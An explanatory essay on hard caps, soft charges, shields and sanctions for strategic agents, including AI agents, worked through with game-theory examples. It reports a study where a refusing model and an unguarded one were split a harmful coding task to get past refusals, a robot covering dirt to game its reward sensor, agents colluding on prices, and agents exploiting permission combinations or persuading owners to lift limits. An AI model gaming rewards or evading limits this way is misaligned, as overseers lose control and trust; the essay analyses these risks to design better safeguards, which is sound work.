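# Caps and guardrails on agents that play strategically

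## What a cap is, and how a strategic player responds to one

A guardrail is a limit on what an agent may do. The agent can be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Examples of guardrails include a fishing quota, a speed limit, a ceiling on a sports team's wage bill, and a rule that a program may spend no more than fifty dollars without asking. The subject has become more pressing because companies now deploy AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) to carry out tasks by calling tools, sending messages and making payments. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for such agents, lists spending caps, separate permissions for each tool and sandboxes (closed-off environments where a mistake does no outside harm) among the guardrails that deployers increasingly use.

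A hard cap makes an action impossible, like a ticket gate that opens only for people with tickets. A soft cap leaves the action possible but adds a penalty, such as the risk of a fine for boarding a train without a ticket. Both are simple when the agent behaves as before up to the limit and then stops. They become harder to handle when the agent can work out how much it loses because of the limit, and the agents around it can work this out too.

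### What stands behind a limit

The weakest backing is a written instruction. For an AI agent this is usually a line in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with such text as probabilistic. The instruction makes a violation less likely, but the agent may misread it, ignore it or follow a contrary instruction from an attacker, and nothing in the prompt can then stop the agent. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also argue that limits in a prompt do not bind in the way that institutions do. An earlier work by the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, *A Grammar of Institutions*, sorts the statements that make up an institution into rules, norms and shared strategies. In their scheme, a rule differs from a norm by having an "or else", a consequence for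 breaking it. A system prompt that forbids something without attaching a consequence is a norm in this sense.

Developers can also put the limit inside the model, which is called trained restraint. They train the model on examples of good conduct, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it refuses or holds back from certain actions without outside enforcement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates such training from runtime guardrails, which are checks that engineers build around a model to run while it works.

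A sanction is a loss that someone imposes on a player after finding that it exceeded a limit. Much of the vocabulary here comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that work under explicit rules. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats sanctions essentially as fines, which a designer can compare by size. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives an example of a chain of sanctions that ends in physical removal. Train passengers ought to buy a ticket before boarding, those who board without one owe a fine, and the guard throws off anyone who refuses to pay it.

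Researchers in that field call it regimentation when the designer removes the option from the start. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) defines regimentation as making it impossible for agents to violate the norm, which may reduce their autonomy. Access control is the software counterpart. An agent with no means of sending email cannot send any, whatever its prompt or training. But removal only blocks the options the designer lists. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes an agent that has permission to read a database and to send email. Each permission has innocent uses, and together they let the agent leak the data.

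Whom a limit binds matters as much as what backs it. A company's prompt for its own agent doesn't bind its competitors' agents, while a fishery-wide quota binds every fleet. Sometimes the technology determines whom a limit can bind. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which presents a guardrail framework for groups of language-model agents, distinguishes two kinds of agent. A guardrail can inspect and stop the tool calls and messages of some agents, but others, such as third-party services, are opaque and expose only an interface for requests and responses. A deployer can therefore bind its own agents closely but can do little more with an outside service than check the requests and responses.

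### Best responses and equilibrium

A strategic player chooses the action that best serves its goal, given the rules and what it expects others to do. The goal can be greedy or generous. The player's best response is the action that best serves its goal against a particular choice by the others. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

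Suppose two fishing fleets work the same bay. With T boats in the bay, each boat catches 30 − T crates of fish, so each one catches less when more go out. For now, assume each fleet can send either 6 or 10 boats. The table shows one fleet's catch in crates.

| | Other fleet sends 6 | Other fleet sends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Send 6 | 108 | 84 |
| Send 10 | 140 | 100 |

If the other fleet sends 6 boats, the best response is 10, which brings in 140 crates instead of 108. If the other fleet sends 10, the best response is still 10, which brings in 100 crates instead of 84. Both fleets reason this way, so in equilibrium each sends 10 boats and gets 100 crates, although each would get 108 if both sent 6. Each player does better by taking more, but all end up worse off when everyone does. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, and it is the standard case for a cap.

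### One agent and one cap

Suppose a fleet can send any number of boats x while the other fleet sends 10. (x can be a fraction if a boat can go out for part of the season.) Each of the x boats brings home 30 − 10 − x crates, so the fleet's total catch is 20x − x². The marginal gain, meaning what a little more activity adds, is 20 − 2x crates per boat. It falls to zero at x = 10, so without a cap the fleet sends 10 boats.

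A hard limit at 6 gives 6. The fleet would like more and cannot have it.

Suppose the cap at 6 is instead a soft one, with a charge of 4 crates for every boat above 6. The fleet keeps adding boats as long as the next one brings in more than the charge, so it stops where 20 − 2x = 4, which is x = 8. The cap reduces the fleet from 10 boats to 8, still above 6. If the charge rises to 8, the fleet stops where 20 − 2x = 8, which is x = 6. Any higher charge also gives 6, and collects nothing because the fleet never exceeds the cap.

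| Limit | Boats | Catch | Charge paid | Left for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hard limit at 6 | 6 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Soft cap at 6, charge 4 | 8 | 96 | 8 | 88 |
| Soft cap at 6, charge 8 or more | 6 | 84 | 0 | 84 |

A soft cap therefore holds if and only if its charge is at least as large as the marginal gain at the cap, which here is 20 − 2 × 6 = 8. The agent's total earnings don't affect this. If violators are fined only when caught, the marginal gain is compared with the chance of being fined times the size of the fine.

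Mathematicians know the same condition from optimisation, where it tells them when they can swap a strict constraint for a penalty and still get the same answer. In the exact penalty method, which *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) sets out, one drops the constraint and subtracts a penalty proportional to any breach. The penalty rate has to exceed the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the amount the best attainable result would improve if the constraint gave way by one unit. For the fleet the multiplier is 8. (A rate of exactly 8 also works here, because each further boat adds less than the one before.)

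Engineers also use soft caps of this kind in training language models. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system for reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers and adjusts towards them. To discourage very long answers, the system deducts a penalty from the reward for correctness. The penalty is zero up to a threshold, then rises linearly to one point over a set interval, and stays at one point beyond that. If the interval is 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), each extra token inside it adds 1/4,000 of a point to the penalty. Training should then favour a longer answer only where the extra length raises the expected score for correctness by more than the added penalty.

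Major League Baseball lets teams spend what they like on players but charges a "luxury tax" on payroll above a threshold, which was $241 million in 2025. According to Sports Illustrated's *Dodgers Part of Combined MLB Record in Luxury Tax Payments for 2025* (2026), the Los Angeles Dodgers, who had also exceeded the threshold in previous years, faced a rate of 50% on the first $20 million above it, 62% on the next $20 million, 95% on the $20 million after that and 110% on everything beyond. Their payroll for tax purposes was $417.3 million and their tax bill was $169.4 million. At the top rate, each extra dollar of salary cost them $2.10 including tax, and they still went $176 million over the threshold. Eight other teams also exceeded it.

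The Chicago Cubs look like the opposite case, a team that stops at the cap instead of treating it as a price. NBC Sports' *The Dodgers shattered MLB’s spending record at $515 million in 2025* (2026) reports that they started the 2026 season $25,000 under that year's threshold of $244 million, while eight teams started above it. Payrolls change during a season, and one opening-day figure proves little about a team's motives. But the figure is consistent with a team for which another dollar of payroll is worth more than a dollar and less than a dollar plus tax.

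### When the others respond too

So far we have held the other fleet at 10 boats, but now we let it respond. If one fleet sends y boats, the other does best by sending (30 − y)/2. Without a limit, the two settle at 10 each, as before.

If the hard limit of 6 applies only to the first fleet, the second fleet's best response rises to 12. The first fleet sends four fewer boats and the second sends two more, so the total falls only from 20 to 18. The first fleet's catch drops to 72 crates, rather than the 84 predicted by the calculation for one agent, and the second fleet's rises to 144. Anyone who watched only the first fleet would miss the two added boats and judge the limit a complete success.

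When the same hard limit applies to both fleets, each catches 108 crates, up from 100 with no limit. The limit reduces a fleet's catch by 28 crates if it applies to that fleet alone.

The soft cap fares worse. In the single-agent calculation, a charge of 8 was just enough to keep a fleet at 6 boats, but it fails when applied to both fleets. If the second fleet keeps to 6, the bay is less crowded, and the first fleet's marginal gain at the cap is 30 − 6 − 12 = 12 crates, which exceeds the charge. Both fleets go over the cap and settle at about 7.3 boats each. In general, the charge needed to hold a fleet at this cap is 18 − y, where y is the number of boats the other fleet sends. The fewer boats the rival sends, the more a fleet gains by exceeding the cap, so the required charge rises from 8 when the rival ignores the limit to 12 when it respects the limit and 18 when it has left the bay.

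Players react differently in other games, and in a contest for a single prize, a cap on every contestant does not necessarily lower the total effort. As with the fleets, though, the effect of a limit depends on how everyone else responds to it, so testing it on one agent alone is not an adequate test.

Developers test most AI guardrails on one system at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes building and testing systems in isolation when they will soon interact. It describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues with two language models, a capable one that refused harmful requests (Claude 3 Opus) and a weaker one without safeguards (Llama 2 70B). When asked for vulnerable computer code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the work and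 the weaker model the rest, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The strategic player was the person dividing up the tasks, and the capable model's refusals would still have passed a test of that model alone. Both models are old, so the rates will not carry over to current systems.

The failure doesn't need a saboteur either. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) cites simulated markets in which individually acceptable agents drifted into charging above competitive prices, and concludes that a system whose parts all comply can still behave unsafely. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (July 2026), a survey, finds that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, such as the one between an agent and its tools, while real failures cross several.

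### Three views of what to do

People disagree about how the designer should address this problem. One view, roughly that of *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, is that the designer should remove the unwanted option, because a barrier in the surrounding software can give a guarantee that instructions and training cannot. Another is that the designer should penalize the option. *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework paper that shares its main title with the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, proposes rules that make compliance each agent's best response, whatever the agent wants. A third view is that the designer should change how the agent chooses. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that when rules cannot distinguish between all the situations they will apply to, they leave a loss that only agents with some concern for others can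 make up.

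## The case for taking the option away

In the fishing example, the charge just large enough to keep one fleet at its cap failed once both fleets faced it. The hard limit worked whatever the other fleet did, and whoever set it didn't need to know what an extra boat was worth.

People who favour hard limits argue that a sanction works only if it makes the agent prefer to comply. The designer therefore has to estimate how much the agent stands to gain from a violation, and update that estimate whenever the agent's situation or its rivals change. Instructions and training also depend on the agent's choice, but a barrier outside the agent works whatever the agent chooses. For example, a payment service with a spending limit declines charges over the limit whether the agent is honest, confused, or persuaded by a web page to pay. A barrier also helps everyone else, because they can plan without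 guarding against the actions it prevents.

### Social laws

The point about planning has a long history in AI. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a Stanford project to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every encounter and start again whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots negotiated or asked a central controller every time they met, they might have little time for anything else.

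Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a compromise called a social law, a set of restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to discuss it. The law also makes the results of each robot's own actions more predictable. A robot turning left at a junction without traffic rules may complete the turn or crash, depending on what the others do, but under the right rules it can count on completing the turn.

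They worked this out in detail for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns, where two robots at the same point count as a collision. Under their first law, for robots that cannot detect one another, every robot moves constantly along one snaking route that passes through every point. No robots collide, but a robot heading for a neighbouring point may have to tour almost the whole grid, which on a 100 by 100 grid means nearly 10,000 steps. Their second law, for robots that can detect others one step away, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original one, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a pattern of movement inside each block. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid takes about 3n under this law, still without collisions.

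The two laws illustrate the main trade-off in designing a hard limit. A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer ways to reach its own goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz call for a law under which every agent can move between any two states in a chosen set of important ones, whatever the other agents lawfully do. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. But the designer has to find the law only once, as long as the system stays the same.

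### Deleting "defect"

Robots in one building may have programmers who are happy to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma like the one between the fleets, is a harder case. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, use these payoffs, shown here for one player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −3 |
| Defect | 3 | −2 |

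A player who defects gets 3 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect, and each gets −2. If the option to defect is removed for both, mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome, and each gets 1. This doesn't require anyone to detect violations or choose the size of a fine.

The restriction has to cover both players. If only one loses the option, the other defects and gets 3, while the restricted player gets −3, which is worse than having no law. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore consider an arrangement in which each agent accepts the restriction on condition that all the others do, and a central authority then guarantees compliance. Even a very cautious agent has a reason to accept, because its guaranteed payoff rises from −2 to 1.

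The arrangement fails without the authority. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, pointed out that the original theory assumed agents would obey, although an agent with a different designer may have no reason to. He looked for stable laws, which are roughly laws that no player gains by breaking while the other player keeps them. The law "always cooperate" is not stable, since a player who faces a cooperator gets 3 by defecting. No other law can guarantee both players a payoff of 1 in this game, so a designer who wants that outcome needs more than a well-chosen law.

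The designer can then use either regimentation, which removes the forbidden option, or enforcement, which attaches consequences to it. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Jones and Sergot with first drawing a distinction of this kind in research on multi-agent systems. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre) illustrates it with a tree of moves in which the forbidden branch pays the agent more than the permitted one. Regimentation cuts off the forbidden branch, while enforcement leaves it in place but makes it irrational to take, for instance by adding a punishment. Regimentation only requires the designer to know where the branch is, while enforcement also requires knowing how much it pays.

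Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace their work on language-model agents back to social laws, but their system relies on enforcement. It leaves the agents' proposals unchanged and attaches consequences to what the agents do.

### How a shield works

An agent that learns by trial and error is much harder to predict than a hand-written program, especially while it is still learning. A shield is a filter between such an agent and its environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield treats the agent as a black box and overrides it only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable.

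*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an earlier shield design to reinforcement learning. The designer first writes the rules the agent must never break, in a formal language that can express timing. A rule can be as simple as "the water in the tank never falls below one litre", or it can require an open valve to stay open for at least three seconds. The designer then builds a model of the environment, which can be coarse but must include everything the real environment might do that affects safety.

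A program turns the statement and the model into a game between the agent and the environment, then computes the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states. Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

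Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading towards a cliff. Suppose the car has 4 cells of road left and is moving at 3 cells per step. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, and it then moves at the new speed. From speed 3, the car needs 3 cells to stop, because it moves 2, then 1, then 0. From speed 2 it needs 1 cell, and from speed 4 it needs 6.

| Choice | Cells left afterwards | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
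|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to 2 | 2 | 1 | Allows it |
| Stay at 3 | 1 | 3 | Blocks it |
| Speed up to 4 | 0 | 6 | Blocks it |

None of the three choices takes the car over the edge on this step, so a filter that checked only this step would allow all of them. After two of them, the car could no longer be saved. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) raises this problem with some shields for groups of agents, which cannot guarantee safety at all times because they look ahead only a fixed number of steps.

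A full shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how well it has learned. This makes shields especially attractive for strategic agents, because the calculation has already covered every action the agent could choose, so nobody has to predict which one it will prefer.

The guarantee holds only if the designer has specified the harms that matter and modeled what the environment can do. The shield also has to identify the current state correctly, every action has to pass through it, and the agent has to start in a state from which it can stay safe. Suppose ice can make the car's brakes fail for one step. From speed 3 the car may then need 6 cells to stop instead of 3, and a shield whose model left out ice would intervene too late. The designer can add ice to the model, but if the shield can't detect when the road is icy, it will also slow the car down on dry roads.

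Other agents are part of the environment too. A shield that must guard against an oncoming car that may swerve at any moment can hardly let its own car drive at all. If both cars have shields that keep them to the right, each shield has less to guard against and can permit more actions. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted the same benefit from social laws, and shields add a way to enforce them.

### Spending limits, individual and shared

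Companies that let AI agents make purchases in 2025 and 2026 could use a much simpler barrier, a spending limit. If an agent pays with a prepaid card that holds $200, the card issuer declines any payment that would bring the total above $200. No one has to model the agent's reasoning or the seller's tricks. In a shield's terms, the state is a single number, the card's balance. Each payment lowers it, and the unsafe states are those below zero.

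What the limit covers depends on where the money is recorded. Noriega and colleagues use a bank account as their example. The bank can make it impossible to overdraw the account because the account exists in its own computers. But it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance, so it can only forbid this and deal with the cheque when it arrives. A purchasing agent can likewise promise money it doesn't have if it has other ways to make commitments. It might accept a subscription that renews every month, or agree by email to a price above its card balance, and its owner may then owe money under an agreement that the card issuer had no chance to block.

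When several agents spend from one budget, the designer also has to choose between a limit for each agent and a limit for the group. Suppose two agents would each spend $80 without a limit, and the company wants to spend no more than $100 in total. It can give each agent a limit of $50. Both then spend $50, and neither has to consider how much the other will spend.

With a shared limit of $100, each agent's best response depends on what the other takes. If one takes $20, the other takes the full $80 it wants. If one takes $70, the other takes the remaining $30. In both cases neither agent can take more and neither wants to take less, so the split is an equilibrium. The same is true of every split from 20/80 to 80/20. The limit fixes the total but not the split, and whoever claims first gets $80 while the other gets $20.

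Claiming first is therefore worth $60 to each agent (if each values a dollar of budget at a dollar), and a strategic agent will give up something to be first. It might buy before comparing prices, or reserve money for purchases it hasn't yet decided on. The shared limit caps the company's total spending but can still make the company worse off, because its agents compete to claim the budget first.

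Individual limits prevent the race but can leave money unused. If one agent would spend $80 on some day and the other only $10, the budget could cover both, but separate limits of $50 would block $30 of the first agent's spending.

Researchers building shields for several agents have run into the same problem. A single shield can check the agents' combined action, but six agents with ten actions each have a million possible combinations. Each agent can instead have a local shield with its own list of permitted actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that starts from one safe combination and adds an action to an agent's list only if every combination the lists would then allow is safe. The agents then don't need to communicate, but the method requires a set of safe combinations that can be split into a separate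 list for each agent.

Splitting the $100 budget into a separate limit for each agent rules out some safe combinations of spending. Suppose the method starts with a limit of $20 for each agent. If it raises the first agent's limit as far as it can, the limits end at $80 and $20. If it alternates between the agents, raising each limit in small steps, they end at $50 each. Both results are safe, and the requirement to stay under $100 gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so someone has to decide how to divide the budget.

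### What the designer has to foresee

The most common complaint about hard limits is that the designer must list the harmful actions in advance. If blocking an action leaves the agent's goal unchanged, the agent will tend to look for the closest unblocked way to reach it, much as people in markets switch from capped goods to uncapped ones. The agent that could read a database and send email could leak data, although nobody had given it permission to do so.

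One reply is to list bad outcomes instead of bad actions. In the cliff example, the designer only has to say that the car must not go over the edge. The calculation then finds the actions that lead there, such as staying at speed 3 with 4 cells left, so nobody has to think of them in advance. A limit on total spending has the same advantage over a limit of $50 per payment, which would allow two payments of $45.

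Another reply is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. This works well for a narrow job such as reordering printer paper, which needs one supplier and one product. But an agent that plans holidays needs to deal with airlines, hotels and strangers' websites, and a list broad enough for that job will also contain ways to do harm. The reply therefore gets weaker as the job gets broader, and people often use an AI agent because the job is broad.

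Listing outcomes also shifts much of the difficulty to detecting them. Shoham and Tennenholtz observed that a law against dumping garbage in public places is useful only to agents that can recognize garbage and public places. A payment service can read the exact amount of a payment, but there is no comparable way to determine whether an email will mislead its recipient. A filter for misleading emails has to rely on a judgement, often another language model's, and a strategic agent may find wording that gets past it.

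Defenders of hard limits can point to some progress with incomplete information. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests shields, a kind of hard limit, on groups of agents that each see only part of the situation. The shields could make the agents safer without hurting their performance, and sometimes improved it. But these shields are for problems that the designer can describe formally, which is hard to do for an email.

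If a barrier can't detect a violation beforehand, it can sometimes check the result and undo it. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with a rule against throwing a six. The only way to prevent a six in advance is to ban throwing the dice, but a barrier can instead allow the throw and cancel it if a six comes up. Similarly, a database can reverse an update, and a payment service can hold a purchase for a day so that it can be cancelled before the money moves. This doesn't work for an email that the recipient has already read.

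Barriers are also better at stopping actions than at bringing them about. A library can refuse to lend a book, but Grossi and colleagues note that it can't make it impossible for borrowers to keep a book longer than the two weeks allowed. Noriega and colleagues make a similar point about a seller who takes the buyer's money and doesn't ship the goods. If the harm comes from something an agent fails to do, the designer has to rely on sanctions or on the agent's willingness to comply.

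Limits meant to isolate AI agents from outside systems failed in several tests in 2026. A defender of hard limits can treat such a failure as an engineering fault that can be fixed for every agent behind the same barrier. That is a fair answer for known flaws, but a more capable agent will probably be better at finding unknown ones.

Finally, a hard limit blocks even the violations that people would want. Grossi and colleagues say this is one reason people sometimes prefer enforcement, because the author of a rule can't foresee every circumstance, and an agent that can break the rule can respond to the circumstances it meets. For example, an ambulance that physically couldn't pass a red light would arrive late.

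The usual remedy is to let a person lift the limit. This removes part of the limit's appeal, because the agent can argue with the person. A purchasing agent with a $200 card can't spend $300, but it can tell its owner that a $300 purchase is urgent, and the owner may know nothing about the purchase except what the agent has reported.

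## The case for putting a price on it

Economists would usually let the purchasing agent exceed its $200 limit and charge its department for the excess. Suppose a company takes 50 cents from a department's budget for every dollar the department's agent spends above $200. A department that wants a $300 purchase now pays $50 extra, so it will buy only if the purchase is worth the money. Nobody outside the department has to judge how urgent the purchase is.

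Economists claim two advantages for charging agents that exceed a limit. Agents will stay within the limit when doing so leaves them better off, so the designer doesn't have to trust anyone's motives. A charge also allows the occasional excess that is worth more than it costs.

### Paying for the rare exception

Suppose a van driver can save time by blocking a loading bay that other drivers share. Blocking the bay costs the others $30. The time saved is worth $10 to the driver on most days, but $200 on one day in fifty. A barrier that always keeps the van out prevents a net loss of $20 on each of the 49 ordinary days, but on the fiftieth it costs the driver $200 to save the others $30.

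With a charge of $30, the driver stays out on ordinary days and pays on the fiftieth. If the money goes to the drivers who had to wait, nobody is worse off. To set the charge, the designer had to know the $30 harm, but not the driver's gains of $10 and $200. A designer therefore needs to estimate the agent's gain only to prevent all violations. To stop just the violations that do more harm than good, the designer can set the charge equal to the harm.

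Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou. It also works in the bay with two fishing fleets, where T boats catch 30 − T crates each. The total catch is greatest with 15 boats, or 7.5 per fleet. At that point, one more boat from either fleet would reduce the other's catch by 7.5 crates, one for each of its boats. If both fleets pay 7.5 crates for every boat they send, they settle at 7.5 boats each. The total catch is then 225 crates, compared with 200 without a limit and 216 under hard limits of 6 boats per fleet. A hard limit of 7.5 boats per fleet would do equally well here, but the charge can do better when the fleets differ in ways the designer can't see, because the fleet that gains more from an extra boat will send more.

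### How large a sanction has to be

A harbour can count boats and bill for each one. Most sanctions reach only the violators that someone catches, so the player has to weigh a certain gain against an uncertain loss. The economist Gary Becker formalised this in 1968. In his model, as Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set it out, a violation is worth its gain minus the chance of detection times the punishment. The player therefore complies when

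p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of being sanctioned, S is the size of the sanction and Δπ is the gain from the violation. This is the deterrence condition. If a violation gains 100 and the sanction is 500, the condition requires detection in at least 20% of cases. A larger sanction allows fewer checks:

| Sanction for a gain of 100 | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
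| 10,000 | 1% |

Raising the fine, as in the last row, costs almost nothing and saves money on checks, but it only works up to the amount a player can pay. If a firm has posted a deposit of 300 and has no other assets that can be collected, a fine of 10,000 takes only 300 from it, and detection has to rise to one case in three to deter it.

The player in this calculation keeps the gain even when caught. If the inspector also takes back the 100, the loss rises to 600 and catching one case in six is enough. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100. Someone who dislikes risk will comply sooner, and someone who doesn't believe the announced detection rate may not comply at all.

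A greedy trader and a charity that diverts money to a good cause can both satisfy the condition, which is why economists say that motives don't matter. That is slightly too strong, because the sanction has to be a loss by the player's own standards, so the designer needs to know something about what the player wants. A fine on a company deters its purchasing agent only if the agent's goal includes the company's money. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nevertheless apply the economists' reasoning to language-model agents, and ask whether the environment makes an agent better off if it complies.

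The designer can also use the condition to price a violation instead of preventing it. If a parking warden catches half the vans that block the loading bay, a fine of $60 makes the expected charge $30. A driver will still block the bay on a day when doing so saves $200, and preventing that too would take a fine of at least $400.

### Smooth charges and sudden penalties

The harbour could charge a fleet for each boat above the cap of 6, or impose one fixed fine for exceeding the cap. The two have very different effects if the designer sets the amount slightly wrong.

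A fleet whose rival sends 10 boats catches 84 crates if it keeps to its cap of 6 boats and 100 if it sends 10. A fixed fine of 16 crates is just enough to stop it exceeding the cap. If the designer sets the fine at 15, the fleet pays it and sends 10 boats, because the fine is the same for four extra boats as for one. With a charge per boat, 8 crates is just enough to hold the cap. If the designer sets the charge at 7, the fleet sends 6.5 boats. Setting the amount one crate too low therefore leads to four extra boats under the fixed fine, but only half an extra boat under the per-boat charge.

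A smooth charge also helps an agent that learns by trying small changes, because it can discover that 8 boats incur a lower charge than 9. Under a fixed fine, the agent would see no reduction until it got back to 6. The penalty for long answers in *DAPO* is smooth over most of its range.

A penalty that jumps at a threshold suits harm that rises sharply at that point. If a bridge fails at 40 tonnes, a small charge for the forty-first tonne makes no sense.

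### Setting the price automatically

So far the designer has known how many crates each boat brings in. Constrained reinforcement learning offers a way to find the right charge without this knowledge. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit on average. Instead of enforcing the limit directly, the usual method gives the agent this score:

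reward − λ × (cost − limit)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which works as the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, a program raises λ if the agent exceeded the limit and lowers it if the agent stayed under the limit, but never below zero. This procedure is called dual ascent.

For example, in the fleet with a cap of 6 boats, the charge starts at zero. After each round, the program raises the charge by one crate for every boat above the cap.

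| Round | Charge per boat | Boats sent | Boats above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

The charge approaches 8, the multiplier from the earlier calculation, although the program only counted boats and never saw the formula for the catch. If both fleets face a cap of 6 and settle into equilibrium after every change, the same procedure takes both charges to 12, the amount needed when both fleets respond. The procedure therefore addresses much of the complaint that a designer must keep re-estimating the gain from a violation.

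Charging for violations also has weaknesses. The fleet exceeds the cap in every round of the table, which is acceptable for a limit on fishing but much less so for a limit on collisions. The limit applies to an average, so an agent allowed one violation a day could commit none for 99 days and 100 on the next. A player that understood the procedure could hold back while the program was setting the charge, then expand its activity once it was fixed.

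Some systems fix λ by hand instead of tuning it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, did this with a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. Its reward depends on a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Trained on that reward, the robot covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing to the bin.

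Osei then deducted 2 points for every covered cell, and 2 points if the robot was still holding dirt when time ran out. Covering a cell raises the sensor's count by only 1, so the robot no longer gains by doing so. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

The charge probably wasn't the only reason this robot did better. Osei also trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500 and gave it 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program had gradually overwritten the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The charge also didn't prevent all the behavior it applied to. The final robot still incurred one charge, and since it had covered nothing, it must have ended the run holding dirt.

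The delay before that charge may be part of the reason. The robot discounts rewards by 5% per step, so a charge of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than the 1 point it gets for picking up dirt now. A late charge has to be larger than an immediate one to have the same effect, and Osei used the same amount for both. Osei's own explanation is that the robot hadn't yet learned an efficient route.

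The same small world allows an exact comparison with a hard limit. There, the rise in the sensor's count always equals deliveries plus charged acts, so if a barrier stopped the robot after K charged acts, deliveries could never fall more than K short of that rise in any episode. The charge can't guarantee that bound because it only makes the acts unattractive, and the outcome depends on how well the robot has learned this. Osei derived the hard limit but didn't test it.

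A charge also has to depend on what the agent does, which is easy to get wrong in training. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small language models on games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, auctions and a simple form of poker. They subtracted three charges from each model's payoff: one for letting hostile opponents exploit it, one for colluding with willing partners, and a Pigouvian one for harm to the wider system.

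Arumugam and colleagues' training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two attempts score 3 and 1, so the first is 1 above the average. Subtracting a charge of 5 from both gives −2 and −4, and the first is still 1 above the average. The charge cancels out, so the model learns nothing from it. In early trials, the researchers saw no improvement from a shared charge over 100 training steps, so they recommend calculating it separately for each attempt. But their published algorithm still subtracts one shared amount from every attempt in a round, which should also cancel out, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement they report came from the charges.

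### When the inspector responds

The deterrence condition treats p as given, like the chance of rain, but someone usually decides how often to inspect and can change that decision in response to the sanction. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) called treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is a game, unlike deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which involves only one decision-maker.

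Suppose a player gains 10 from a violation and loses 50 if an inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting and gains 4 if the inspection catches a violation. In each cell of the table, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −40, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the player always violates, the inspector inspects. If the inspector always inspects, the player complies, and the inspections become a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, the player violates again. In the only equilibrium, both act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to change.

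The player is indifferent when the chance of inspection times 50 equals 10, so the inspector checks 20% of the time. The inspector is indifferent when the chance of a violation times 4 equals 1, so the player violates 25% of the time.

Doubling the sanction to 100 halves the number of inspections and their cost, because the player is now indifferent when the inspector checks 10% of the time. The inspector's costs and rewards haven't changed, so the player still violates 25% of the time.

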